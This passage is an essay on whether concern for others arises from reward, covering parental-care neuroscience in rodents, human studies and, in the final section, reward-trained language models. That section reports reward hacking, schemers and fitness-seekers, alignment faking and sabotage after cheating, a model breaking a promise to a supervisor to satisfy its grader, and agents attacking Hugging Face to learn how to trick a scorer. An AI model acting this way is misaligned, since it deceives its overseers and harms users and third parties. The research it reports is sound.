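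Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and the learning that extends them, and fairly confident about how the brain reads other people's feelings. He thinks his account of the social circuits is oversimplified at best. He places these circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which also contain circuits involved in maternal behaviour, but he can't say exactly which cells are involved. He wants to understand them partly because he hopes to make future AI care about people.

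### Why sympathy also rewards looking away

Sympathy Reward depends on how another person seems to be doing, so a parent can improve it by changing either the child's condition or his own impression of it. Suppose a father's daughter is crying, and he gets a reward of −1 for each minute he listens. He expects her to cry for ten minutes. Feeding her would stop the crying at once, but the effort carries a reward of −3. Putting on headphones carries a reward of 0 and would stop him thinking about her.

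- If he listens and does nothing, he gets −10.
- If he feeds her, he gets −3.
- If he puts on the headphones, he gets 0.

With no other reward at stake, he will learn to put on the headphones. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists several less obvious ways to achieve the same thing. People can come to see someone who is suffering as an enemy, as unimportant or as hardly a person at all, or they can persuade themselves that the sufferer is really fine. Byrnes thinks all of these happen, and that we need to explain why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend.

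Part of his answer is what he calls *Approval Reward*, the pleasure of being liked and admired. People enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate because others would admire them for it. If the father would feel ashamed to be someone who ignores his daughter, and the shame is worth −4, then feeding her becomes the better choice. This could work even in private, since he only has to imagine what others would think. It may help explain why participants in Fultz and Batson's experiment offered to help Janet in secret. But this part of the father's motivation is less clearly about his daughter.

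Byrnes mentions other influences that don't depend on approval. Anxiety can force a person's attention back to what they are trying to ignore, so the father may keep taking off the headphones to listen. Love and a general drive to think about other people may also keep his daughter in his thoughts. A reward function that contained only sympathy would probably produce unreliable parents, and a designer who copied only sympathy into an AI system could expect its care to be unreliable too.

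### Whether the reward is already a terminal value

A reward function that responds to a child's wellbeing makes certain desires likely, but it isn't itself a desire. Byrnes distinguishes innate drives, which are circuits that produce reward, from desires, which are learned. On his account, if an idea is active just before a reward, it comes to seem good as an end in itself. A new father can have the drive before he wants anything for his daughter in particular. When she first settles in his arms, his relief makes whatever he was thinking about seem good, which might be her or the song he was singing.

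Yoshida and Man's agents show that a learner's reward can depend on another's welfare without the learner caring about it. Some Possessors, the agents with food, had a drive that included the Partner's drive, but they could not observe the Partner's energy. They passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it. Since they had no information about the Partner's welfare, it is hard to see how they could have wanted it. Possessors that could also observe the Partner adjusted their help to its needs, which is closer to care. But nobody tested whether they would find a new way to help if passing food stopped working, so they may have learned only a more complicated habit.

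A planner's reward function can act as a terminal value without further learning. In the deception test, a parent who uses her reward function to judge what would actually happen to her child refuses the pill, while one who predicts the reward signal she will receive takes it. Both can have the same reward function, but only the first values her child's good for its own sake.

Byrnes's account suggests that people are more complicated than either planner. Since Sympathy Reward responds to beliefs, a mother who considers taking the pill gets negative reward as soon as she pictures her child going hungry. This could teach her to reject such plans, even if she knows she would feel content after carrying them out.

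The argument that learning removes concern for others also fails if the reward is inborn. If the learner received a reward of 2 each time Joe ate a cookie, and already valued his eating at 2, that value would not change. With the same learning rate of 0.1, a learner that began with no concern for Joe would value his eating at about 1.3 after ten cookies. Singh and colleagues describe a related contrast in engineering. Developers sometimes add *shaping rewards*, which speed up learning but don't change which policy is best. Adding them is equivalent to giving the learner different starting values, which it eventually unlearns, whereas the effect of a lasting part of the reward function doesn't wear off.

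By the same reasoning, desires that depend on an innate drive should weaken when that drive weakens. Byrnes accepts this, since he thinks people unlearn desires that stop predicting reward. The parent's care then depends on her reward function, but as Garson argued about pleasure, this doesn't make reward what she cares about.

What a learner cares about depends on which events bring reward. Byrnes notes that Sympathy Reward alone would give people some motivation to slip a cheering drug into an unhappy friend's drink against her wishes. He thinks Approval Reward usually outweighs this motivation. Similarly, a parent with a strong drive to see her child happy might give in to every demand for sweets. Learning can correct some of these mistakes. If a father finds out that a baby can sleep peacefully with a dangerous fever, a sleeping face may no longer reassure him, and he will want to feel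 her forehead.

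## What the brains and experience of parents show

Yoshida and Man's simulated agents passed food to a hungry partner because the programmers had added the partner's need to the agents' reward. Nobody wrote the reward functions of mice and rats, but neuroscientists can switch groups of their neurons on and off and observe how parental care changes. Rodent mothers build a nest, carry stray pups back to it (called *retrieval*), groom their pups, and crouch over them to nurse.

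### Circuits for care

The main centre for parental behaviour is the medial preoptic area, a small region of the hypothalamus. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) reports that female rats with damage there stop retrieving and grooming pups and building nests, although they move and perceive more or less normally. Later studies found similar effects in mice, marmosets and sheep. Electrical stimulation of the area can make virgin females, and even males, behave like mothers.

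Other neurons, in a neighbouring region, promote attacks on pups in mice of both sexes. These neurons and a group in the medial preoptic area inhibit each other, and an animal's reproductive state shifts the balance between them. Virgin male mice typically attack pups. If researchers disable the organ that detects chemical cues from the pups' bodies, the males stop attacking and start looking after them, so they evidently already had the capacity for care.

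Young mice provide more direct evidence that some care is innate. Jamieson and Kohl describe a recent preprint reporting that mice begin looking after pups abruptly between days 14 and 15 of life, whether or not they have had the relevant social experience. Certain medial preoptic neurons began responding to pups at the same time. Mice that young have had very little time to learn that looking after pups is rewarding, so if the finding holds up, care in mice passes the timing test that psychologists once applied to curiosity.

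An innate circuit could still either make pups rewarding and leave the animal to learn how to respond to them, or produce the caring actions directly. The anatomy allows both. Medial preoptic neurons influence the *ventral tegmental area*, whose neurons release dopamine and take part in learning from reward. Medial preoptic neurons also connect to a part of the midbrain that helps produce the movements of grooming and retrieval.

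### Hormones and exposure to pups

Pregnancy prepares this circuit before the pups are born. The hormones progesterone and oestradiol rise, and by late pregnancy female mice look after pups as well as mothers do. When researchers removed the receptors for either hormone from one group of medial preoptic neurons, this improvement disappeared. Oxytocin then surges at birth. Mice that lack oxytocin or its receptor are slower to start caring for pups, but their care is close to normal once they start.

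Hormones therefore seem to matter most at the beginning. *Transcriptome Sequencing in the Preoptic Region of Rat Dams* describes the same pattern in rats, whose maternal behaviour continues after steroid hormones have fallen to low levels. Contact with the pups maintains the behaviour.

Contact with pups can also start maternal care. A virgin female rat usually avoids or ignores pups at first, but if she meets them every day, she begins to retrieve them, lick them and crouch over them as if nursing. Researchers call this *sensitisation*. Day and Shea report in *Dopamine dynamics underlying maternal motivation and reward* that rats need several days of exposure, while virgin mice can retrieve pups without it. Sensitisation works in males too, and in females without ovaries or a pituitary gland, so it doesn't depend on the hormones those organs make. The effect can last for weeks or months.

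A sensitised rat resembles the mother in Allport's example, who came to love her son by looking after him. The rat's change also fits Gopnik's claim that caring for someone produces love for them. But sensitisation seems to act on the same core circuit that hormones prepare in mothers. Experience turned on a system the rat already had, so this case doesn't show that experience could create concern in an animal that lacks such a system.

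Exposure to pups also affects how hungry mice treat them. Hungry virgin female mice may neglect or attack pups, because hunger neurons inhibit the medial preoptic area. Jamieson and Kohl report that food deprivation did not make sensitised virgins attack. The presence of pups can also make hungry mice eat less. Both findings concern food, and nobody knows whether the mice felt worse for it, as costly care would require.

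### Dopamine and learning to retrieve

Virgin mice retrieve pups faster with practice. In *A reinforcement learning algorithm shapes maternal care in mice* (2022), Xie, Huang and colleagues asked whether the mice learn this from reward prediction errors. They recorded from dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, which often signal such errors when an animal gets food.

The neurons became active when a mouse touched a pup and peaked just after she lifted it. At first the response was about as large as the one to an unexpected treat. It shrank over the following days in mice that had plenty of practice, but stayed large in mice that had only one short session a day and improved less. Mice also tended to approach a pup faster on the trial after a strong response.

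To separate the effect of surprise from that of contact itself, Xie and colleagues trained mice with two tones. One meant that a pup was probably behind a sliding door, and the other meant that it probably wasn't. Each tone was right more than 90% of the time. Suppose touching a pup is worth 10 to the mouse, and she expects one with a probability of 0.9 after the first tone and 0.1 after the second. If she touches a pup, her prediction error should be 1 after the first tone and 9 after the second. If there is no pup, it should be −9 after the first tone and −1 after the second.

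| What happens | Reward expected | Prediction error | What the neurons did |
|---|---|---|---|
| She expects a pup and finds one | 9 | 1 | Responded as she entered |
| She expects no pup and finds one | 1 | 9 | Responded more strongly |
| She expects a pup and finds none | 9 | −9 | Dipped slightly after she had searched |

The pattern fits, although the numbers in the middle columns are invented. With training, the neurons' response to the pup weakened and their response to the opening door strengthened, as one would expect if the door had come to predict a pup. But the neurons barely responded to the tones, which surprised the researchers because the tones came earlier and carried the information.

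Recordings alone can't show that the dopamine signal caused the learning, so in a final experiment Xie and colleagues gave seven mice a protein that let light switch off their dopamine neurons, and gave eight others a harmless protein for comparison. On every other trial for four days, a camera tracked the mouse and the light came on while her snout was within a 6.6-centimetre-wide circle centred on where the pup had been placed.

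The seven mice were much slower to bring pups back at first and needed more trials to catch up, mainly because they took longer to approach. They were equally slow on trials with and without the light, so switching off the neurons reduced what a mouse learned from touching a pup but didn't stop her from retrieving the one in front of her. Switching off medial preoptic neurons has a more immediate effect. In *Medial preoptic area in mice is capable of mediating sexually dimorphic behaviors*, when researchers switched off these neurons in females near a pup, the females still touched it but were less likely to carry it home.

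The published version, *A dopaminergic reward prediction error signal shapes maternal behavior in mice*, concludes that "social contact itself is the primary reward". This is good evidence against the view that rodents learn to care for pups only because it brings food or some other familiar reward. The experiments used small groups of virgin females. The mice with silenced neurons also learned eventually, so they may have had other ways to improve.

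Two studies suggest that disappointment and distress play a part too. *The Lateral Habenula Is Necessary for Maternal Behavior* (Benedict, Cudmore and colleagues, 2025) found that mouse mothers severely neglected their own pups after damage to the lateral habenula, a region that helps the brain respond to unpleasant events. Silencing the region for a long period impaired first-time mothers' ability to learn to retrieve pups. *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area* (Pérez-Gozalbo, Gutiérrez-Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studied a region that restrains dopamine neurons. The abstract of an earlier version, *Brain coding of maternal motivation*, reports that this region was more active when rat mothers without their pups encountered cues that predicted the pups. The researchers think the region may help to register that an expected pup is missing.

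### Working for pups and choosing them over cocaine

Rodents will also work to get pups. In the late 1960s, the psychologist W. E. Wilsoncroft let mother rats press a bar that delivered a pup into the cage. They carried each pup to the nest and came back to press again, hundreds of times within a few hours. In a 1964 experiment, pressing a bar opened a door to a pup that the mother could take to her nest. The experimenter removed pups from the nest to keep up the supply, and the mothers went on pressing at a high rate.

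Mothers work harder for pups than other females do. *Wired for motherhood* cites an experiment in which nursing mice pressed a lever to get a pup at a much higher rate than virgins did. In its own tests, mothers picked up a pup as soon as they sniffed it, while virgins who had learned to care for pups hesitated on the first day.

Researchers comparing pups with cocaine have mostly used a *place preference* test. The animal spends time with pups in one chamber and on cocaine in another, and later chooses between the two chambers when both are empty. In *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli*, training took place twice a day from the fourth to the seventh day after birth, with cocaine injections of 1 or 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

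Day and Shea report that on the eighth day after birth, mother rats prefer pups to cocaine. *What can challenging reproductive contexts tell us about the rat's maternal behavior?* adds that in the first week, mothers come to prefer a chamber associated with pups but not one associated with food. Pups become less attractive as they grow, and later in the nursing period mothers tend to choose a chamber associated with cocaine instead. According to *Altered Dopamine Signaling in Naturally Occurring Maternal Neglect*, brain scans show that reward regions respond much more to pups than to cocaine in nursing rats, and the other way round in virgins.

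Jamieson and Kohl say the cocaine comparison used lever pressing, but the other accounts say it used place preference. The difference matters a little, because lever pressing measures how hard an animal will work for something, while place preference measures where it likes to spend its time. Both tests show that newborn pups are very attractive to their mothers, and that the attraction varies with the mother's condition and the age of her young.

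### What the animals are trying to achieve

A mouse that retrieves a pup might want to touch it, carry it, have it in the nest, or keep it alive. Day and Shea set out three hypotheses about what she ultimately wants.

- She wants the pup in the nest so that she can nurse and groom it, and everything up to that point is a means.
- She wants contact with the pup, and picking it up and carrying it home are what she does once she has it, much as a hungry animal chews food it has found.
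- She first wants contact, and once she has the pup in her mouth she wants to get to the nest.

In a 1973 experiment by Van Hemel, virgin female mice could press one lever for a pup behind a barrier or another for a pup they could carry to a nest. They preferred the pup they could carry. When Van Hemel swapped the levers, five of the six mice learned to press the other one, so most were following the outcome and not just repeating a movement. The mice evidently wanted more than to be near a pup.

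But mothers who kept pressing while the experimenter emptied the nest might have wanted to retrieve pups for its own sake, or they might have wanted a full nest and never got one. Neither is quite a desire for the pups' welfare. A mother who wanted her pups to do well should be willing to try something new when retrieval no longer helps them, for example if the nest has become dangerously hot and they are safer outside. The retrieval experiments didn't test this.

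The dopamine results leave the same gap. They show that contact with a pup trains the mouse, but as Garson argued about pleasure, the event that strengthens a desire needn't be what the desire is for. The reward signal would look the same whether the mouse came to want contact itself or something that has accompanied contact, such as the pup being safe.

### Care that doesn't need dopamine

Some parental actions survive when the dopamine system is badly damaged. In a 1991 study, researchers damaged the dopamine neurons of nursing rats. The mothers had lasting trouble retrieving their pups, but they still nursed and defended them and built nests. Mothers given the same injury during pregnancy seemed not to respond to their pups at all. So dopamine may be necessary to start nursing but not to continue it.

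Nursing is the clearest candidate for care that is built in by something other than reward. When her pups suckle, a mother rat arches her back over the litter, a posture that depends partly on the midbrain. If this posture is a reflex triggered by touch, it need not involve any desire for the pups' welfare. But not all of nursing is this simple. Day and Shea point out that some ways of interfering with the ventral tegmental area disrupt it.

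Another built-in mechanism removes an obstacle to care. A rat that senses danger often freezes, which may save the rat but doesn't help her pups. *Freezing suppression by oxytocin in central amygdala allows alternate defensive behaviours* reports that oxytocin released in the amygdala suppresses freezing in mothers, which allows them to protect their young. A mother may therefore protect her pups because she is less inclined to freeze, without having learned that protecting them brings reward.

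The psychologist Stephanie Preston argued in 2013 that human altruism grew out of mechanisms like these, and that the urge to rescue a stranger is an extension of the urge to retrieve offspring. Rodents already retrieve pups that aren't their own, so the response was never restricted to an animal's own young. On her account, when someone is in trouble, a system that favours avoiding the situation competes with one that favours approaching it. People are most likely to feel an urge to help when they know what to do and the victim is helpless, distressed and in immediate need.

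Preston's account would explain why someone might jump into a pond after a drowning child and later throw away a letter from a famine charity. But a person who weighs up the good she could do might act the same way, because a child within reach is much easier to help than a stranger abroad. The account would also explain how people sometimes rescue others before having time to think. It is less convincing about slow and deliberate help, such as the dying man's savings for his children.

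Preston's account also includes reward, since the circuit she describes includes the dopamine system and rodents find retrieving pups rewarding. If she is right, evolution gave people both an urge to approach someone in need and a reward for doing so. The urge alone wouldn't count as costly care, because a person could feel it without wanting the other person to be well, just as a mouse might want to carry a pup without wanting the pup to be well. But such a desire could begin with the urge, because someone who keeps acting on it finds out what helps the other person.

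### Wanting without enjoying

Mother rats that press levers for pups do not necessarily enjoy them. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that how much an animal wants something can differ from how much it enjoys it. The comparison with cocaine may therefore not be a sign of the "exceptional hedonic valence" of offspring, as Jamieson and Kohl take it to be.

Berridge uses *liking* to mean the pleasure something gives. He measures it in rats by their faces, since rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. He uses *wanting* to mean the pull that makes an animal approach something and work for it. Rats with almost no dopamine still like food but no longer want it. They will starve in front of food unless someone feeds them, yet they still lick their lips when sugar touches their tongues.

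The opposite can happen too, when an animal pursues something more without enjoying it more. When Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated part of the hypothalamus in rats, the rats ate more but showed no more pleasure at the taste, and if anything seemed to find it slightly worse. In a 2020 experiment, Berridge's group stimulated rats' amygdalas whenever they touched a rod that gave them an electric shock. Some kept going back to it.

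Dopamine matters more for wanting than for liking, so the experiments on dopamine and retrieval are little evidence of whether the mice enjoyed the pups. Berridge links opioids to pleasure, but in rats, morphine suppresses maternal behaviour and blocking opioid receptors increases nursing. We would expect the reverse if mothers nursed for opioid pleasure. This evidence is weak, though, because the drugs have many other effects.

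Some women suddenly feel miserable as their milk lets down, a condition called *dysphoric milk ejection reflex*. Day and Shea attribute it to an abrupt fall in dopamine. A woman who keeps breastfeeding despite this isn't doing it for immediate pleasure, though she might be doing it for the relief afterwards, from habit or because she thinks she should.

Berridge's distinction is a problem for the hedonist view that all motivation is a search for pleasure, because the shock rod motivated the rats without giving them any pleasure. It is also a problem for Garson's view that a desire lasts only because of its association with pleasure, since dopamine might sustain a desire after the pleasure has gone. The distinction gives less support to altruism, because an addict can want a drug he no longer enjoys, and his wanting isn't concern for anybody. The same may be true of a father who gets out of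 bed when his baby cries, unless he wants the baby to be all right.

### How parents rate time with their children

If parents looked after children for enjoyment, they would probably enjoy it more than most alternatives. In 2004, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked 909 working women in Texas to divide the previous day into episodes and say what they had been doing and how they had felt. On a scale from 0 to 6, the women's positive feelings averaged 3.86 while looking after their children, compared with 4.19 while watching television and 3.73 while doing housework.

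This result concerns only episodes in which a woman named childcare as what she was doing, which would include arguments about bedtime and might leave out a pleasant family dinner. It became famous as evidence that children don't make their parents happy, which is a broader claim. The women felt better in their children's company than when they were alone.

Mathew White and Paul Dolan used a similar method in 2009 but also asked people what they thought about each activity, for instance whether it was rewarding. They rated time with children relatively low on pleasure and high on reward. ("Rewarding" here has its everyday sense, roughly that the time seemed worthwhile.) Parents who judged only by how they felt would have a reason to spend less time with their children than parents who also considered what the time was for.

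Later studies found more enjoyment. In 2013, Katherine Nelson and colleagues reported that parents felt better while looking after their children than during the rest of their day. In 2016, Kelly Musick and colleagues used a large American time-use survey to show that parents generally felt better in activities with their children than without them. Mothers were less happy, more stressed and more tired than fathers during time with children. The researchers linked part of this difference to mothers doing more of the basic care and fathers more of the playing.

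So parents don't typically suffer through childcare. How they feel on average is also weak evidence about costly care, which depends on what a parent does when looking after a child feels worse than not doing so. Such occasions are clearly common. Most parents both take their children to the park and get up to feed them at four in the morning, and enjoying the first doesn't make the second less unpleasant.

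A hedonist could reply that parents may expect more pleasure than they get, or may be avoiding guilt. They may also get pleasure from thinking their time was worthwhile, in which case White and Dolan's second measure also partly measures feeling. By Butler's argument, a mother who finds a dull hour worthwhile probably already cared about her child, though she may still have spent the hour for the satisfaction.

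### Learning when one's own gain hurts someone else

People differ in how much they will give up for strangers, just as parents differ in how much they give up for their children. In 2023, neuroscientists published experiments that measured this difference among strangers while they learned. Participants repeatedly chose between two symbols whose effects they didn't know at first. One symbol usually brought the participant more money and gave another person a painful electric shock. The other usually brought less money and gave that person a shock too weak to hurt. Each symbol had its usual effects 80% of the time, and participants saw the other person's reaction on video.

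Of the 79 online participants, 29 learned to choose the considerate symbol, 24 learned to choose the lucrative one, and 26 showed no clear preference. Most of the people who did the task in a brain scanner learned to choose the considerate symbol.

The researchers compared several models of how people had learned. The best one kept separate estimates of the money and the shocks. It gave each person a weight for money between 0 and 1, and the rest of the weight went to the other person's pain. If a good outcome scores 1 and a bad one −1, the lucrative symbol has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for money and −0.6 for shocks.

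- For someone with a weight of 0.7 on money, the lucrative symbol is worth 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the considerate one −0.24.
- For someone with a weight of 0.3, the values are the other way round.

Both people learn from prediction errors in the same way, but they end up making opposite choices because each learns the action that suits their own weights. A parent would learn in much the same way for a given w.

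The experiment included a version of the test that Adams and Dickinson gave their rats. After ten choices, the researchers sometimes announced that there would be no more shocks, or no more money. Considerate participants largely lost their preference once they heard that the shocks would stop, before they had seen any further results, so they had been choosing with the shocks in mind, not from habit. When the researchers removed the money instead, these participants kept their preference. Lucrative participants showed the opposite pattern.

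People who chose the money still noticed the pain. They could report which symbol was more likely to cause it, though less accurately than they could report which one paid. In brain scans, regions that respond to other people's pain tracked unexpected shocks regardless of what a participant preferred, while a region at the front of the brain that represents value reflected the preference. Like Yoshida and Man's agents, people can notice another's condition without being moved by it.

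Considerate participants may still have been protecting themselves, because every painful shock came with a video of someone in pain. Ending the shocks also ended the videos, so the announcement would have changed the choices of someone who only hated watching. Batson dealt with this problem by letting people leave. A similar experiment could let participants turn off the video while the shocks continued. Genes, upbringing or both had also formed the participants' weights before they arrived, so an hour of learning which symbol did what couldn't reveal how they had acquired them.

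## Whether language models trained by reward care or seek reward

Developers can study how training shaped a language model, the kind of system behind a chat assistant, by comparing copies saved at different stages of training. They can also train it again on different material. Nobody can rerun a person's childhood in this way to find out how they came to care about others.

Suppose a mother writes to a chat assistant at night because her two-month-old has a fever. The assistant tells her that a baby this young needs a doctor tonight, asks how he is feeding, and adds that she was right to check. A nurse who wrote this would probably care about the baby, but the assistant may have written it for different reasons.

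### Kindness before reward

A language model first learns by imitation. In *pre-training*, it learns from an enormous amount of human writing to predict how a passage continues. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting people's words well requires modelling those people. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. A model with only pre-training continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. Human writing also includes many exchanges in which someone reassures a worried parent, so a model can learn how a kind nurse would answer one.

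A pre-trained model can act as a crude assistant without being rewarded for helping. Marks and colleagues describe how Askell and colleagues got a model to do this in 2021 by beginning its text with fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully. The most likely continuation of the next conversation was then another helpful reply.

Developers usually then train the model on example conversations that show how they want the assistant to behave, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*. They can also describe that behaviour instead of demonstrating it. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never shown it an example.

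Reinforcement learning typically comes after this. The reward comes from a *grader*, which might be a second model that predicts people's preferences or a set of automatic tests for computer code.

In the usual story about people, reward comes first and concern for others grows out of it, as it would if parents learned to care from self-regarding reward. A language model, however, can write kindly before it has received any reward, so we need to ask what reinforcement does to the kindness already there. Even if people's concern for others depends on reward, a model can copy how that concern sounds without the rewards that sustain it in people.

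It is also unclear whether any kindness would belong to the model or to the character it plays. Marks and colleagues think of the assistant as a character that the model has learned to play and that later training refines. They are unsure how completely this explains what assistants do, because the model might also have aims of its own. If it does, it could play a kind character without caring about anyone, as an actor can play a devoted nurse without caring about patients. But if the model has no aims beyond continuing the text as the character would, there may be no separate agent behind the character.

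### What a language model could lose

For a parent, the cost of care is a worse experience. Nobody knows whether language models have experiences, so a test of whether they care needs another measure of cost. Researchers could count as a cost the loss of anything the model otherwise reliably acts to get or keep, whether or not it feels anything about losing it. At least three things might qualify.

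- Reward. A frank answer may score lower than a flattering one. Reward usually stops arriving when training ends, but a model can still pass up an answer that it expects a grader to like.
- Success at a task. A model that normally finishes its coding jobs may have to leave one unfinished to keep a promise.
- Its own continuation. Developers may retrain or replace a model if they dislike what it does.

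Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a possible kind of AI system, an *influence-seeker*, that would give up reward to keep its influence over what the deployed system does. Such a system would accept a low score to avoid being replaced.

None of these is automatically a cost. For example, a model that abandons coding jobs for trivial reasons loses nothing by abandoning one to keep a promise.

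### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Suppose training has rewarded the assistant for thousands of good answers to worried parents. As with the robot that fed a baby, there are three main explanations of what it has learned.

- It seeks reward. It recommends a doctor because it expects a grader to approve.
- It has values that happened to earn reward. It recommends a doctor because it wants the baby to get well, or perhaps because it wants to be truthful.
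- It follows habits that depend on the context. It has learned a reassuring manner for worried parents and some tricks for passing coding tests, with no single aim behind them.

The *behavioural selection model*, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, helps to explain why such different motives can look alike. It treats training as a process that selects patterns of thought according to the actions they lead to.

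Suppose a model can pass a coding test by copying in the expected answers instead of solving the problem. If it passes this way, it gets a high score, which strengthens whatever pattern of thought led to the copying. That pattern then has more influence on the model that people eventually use.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post by one of the two, describes several motives that would do well in this process. A *fitness-seeker* wants the score, or the influence that follows from it, for its own sake. A *schemer* has a more distant goal, such as long-term power, and gets high scores to survive training. A *kludge* has a mix of narrower wants, such as making tests pass and telling users what they like to hear. A model with any of these motives would copy the answers, so the copying doesn't show which one it has.

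Care does less well in this process, for the reason Christiano gave. A model that refused to flatter its users would score lower whenever the grader preferred flattery. Care could survive as one part of a kludge, but the model might then stop acting on it wherever doing so had lowered the score.

Redwood Research suggests that training might favour fitness-seekers because every task can strengthen a single goal that applies to all tasks, whereas separate wants would each be strengthened by only some tasks. A schemer also has a single goal, but it needs extra reasoning about why high scores serve that goal. Training never requires this reasoning, so it might weaken. Redwood Research regards the outcome as far from certain. Imitation could give care an advantage, because it makes a kind character available before reinforcement begins.

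A model has probably read about reward and training too. But *Demand characteristics*, drawing on Turner's argument about reward, points out that knowing about a training signal is different from being driven by it.

The explanations make different predictions once the highest score and the user's good come apart.

| Situation | Model that seeks reward | Model that wants the user to be well | Model that follows habits |
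|---|---|---|---|
| The most helpful answer scores highest | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| The model knows that a harmful answer would score highest | Gives the harmful answer | Helps | Depends on what earned reward in similar cases |
| The task is unfamiliar and has no grader | Hard to predict, since it may act as if it were still in training | Looks for a way to help | Does whatever worked in the tasks this one resembles |

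The behavioural selection model can't predict how thinking about its own motives would change what an AI system wants. The later post acknowledges this and says that such reflection might be the main cause of AI motivations.

### What models learn from cheating

*Reward hacking* means getting reward in a way the developers didn't intend, such as copying the answers to a test. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained in four kinds of game with loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to. This alone doesn't show that a model wants reward, since it may have learned only a few tricks. Researchers have therefore looked at what else changes when a model learns to cheat.

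In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that they had first trained on documents describing possible cheats, and that then learned to cheat in coding environments from the company's real training. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage, cooperating with malicious people and pretending to share their developers' aims.

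Marks and colleagues think results like this occur because training a model to do something makes its character more like that of someone who would do it. In earlier experiments, models trained to slip security flaws into code later said they wanted to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts openly asked for flawed code, because the models were then just following instructions. Similarly, a child who learns to bluff at cards doesn't usually conclude that she is a liar. Prompts of this kind also prevented the wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's study.

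If this is right, the size of a reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns from it. Rewarding the assistant for comforting the mother might strengthen a kind character or a manipulative one, depending on which would be more likely to give that answer.

Yudelson and Ivanov got a different result in their own experiment, which trained two models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, by reinforcement alone, without documents about cheating. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first. But training had essentially no effect on their results in the six tests of wider misbehaviour from Anthropic's study. The researchers then told the models during training that cheating was terrible and evil, to see whether cheating anyway would make them misbehave more widely. Cheating fell for a while and recovered, but wider misbehaviour still didn't appear.

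Yudelson and Ivanov think their models mainly learned a set of tricks. Cheating increased most in tasks that resembled the training and much less in others, whereas a general desire for reward should have increased it wherever there was a score to exploit. In a maze task, for example, the model seldom looked for the file that calculated its reward, though it exploited the file the few times it found it.

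This is fairly good evidence that these two models have context-dependent habits, but it isn't conclusive, because a model could be motivated by reward and still be bad at searching for it. Almost all the training tasks also involved software, and longer training might have produced a more general motive. When the UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment on open models, the models cheated consistently but only sometimes became misaligned in other ways.

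### Siding with the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models side with their graders against users or developers. They count a model as reward-seeking to the degree that its beliefs about what the grader rewards change its behaviour. This definition is broader than wanting reward as an end, since a schemer would also pay attention to its grader.

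The researchers tested whether a model follows its grader by changing its beliefs through training on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. Just telling a model what its grader likes is a poor test because the model may recognise it as one. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward it for doing so. In the training, one copy of a model learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones, while another copy learned the reverse. If each copy adopts the style it thinks the grader likes, the model is following the grader. The preferences have to conflict because a model taught only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

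The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified which of these a model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

They then examined four copies of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive points in a training run for capability that included no safety training. Across fourteen sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run. Its preferences between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed much less.

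In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
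|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though this meant failing the task and disappointing OpenAI's leadership. It was rarely willing to give up reward to be honest.

Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. The documents never mentioned the cheats GPT-OSS had learned, so learning to cheat evidently made it much more responsive to graders in general. But these were coding tasks like the ones it had trained on, so it may have learned a habit of pleasing graders that appears mainly in coding.

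Newer models show signs of the same thing. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of reasoning about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. The model was therefore using that representation at least some of the time.

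A case from July 2026 points the same way, though it was not an experiment. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity skills test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports what the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found in August when they studied the agents' records. The agents could already produce answers to the test, and their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

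An agent that wanted only to solve the problems would have had little reason to study the scorer. But training may have given the agents a habit of getting answers past graders, and that habit could persist whether or not they wanted reward. OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst on tasks that might have been impossible, so they may also have turned to the scorer because honest attempts kept failing.

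The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. A preference about quotation marks, or even a promise to a supervisor, is only loosely related to anyone's welfare. The experiments show that reinforcement can make a model attend more to its grader, but they didn't measure whether it had ever cared about the people it worked for.

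### Values that persist through reinforcement

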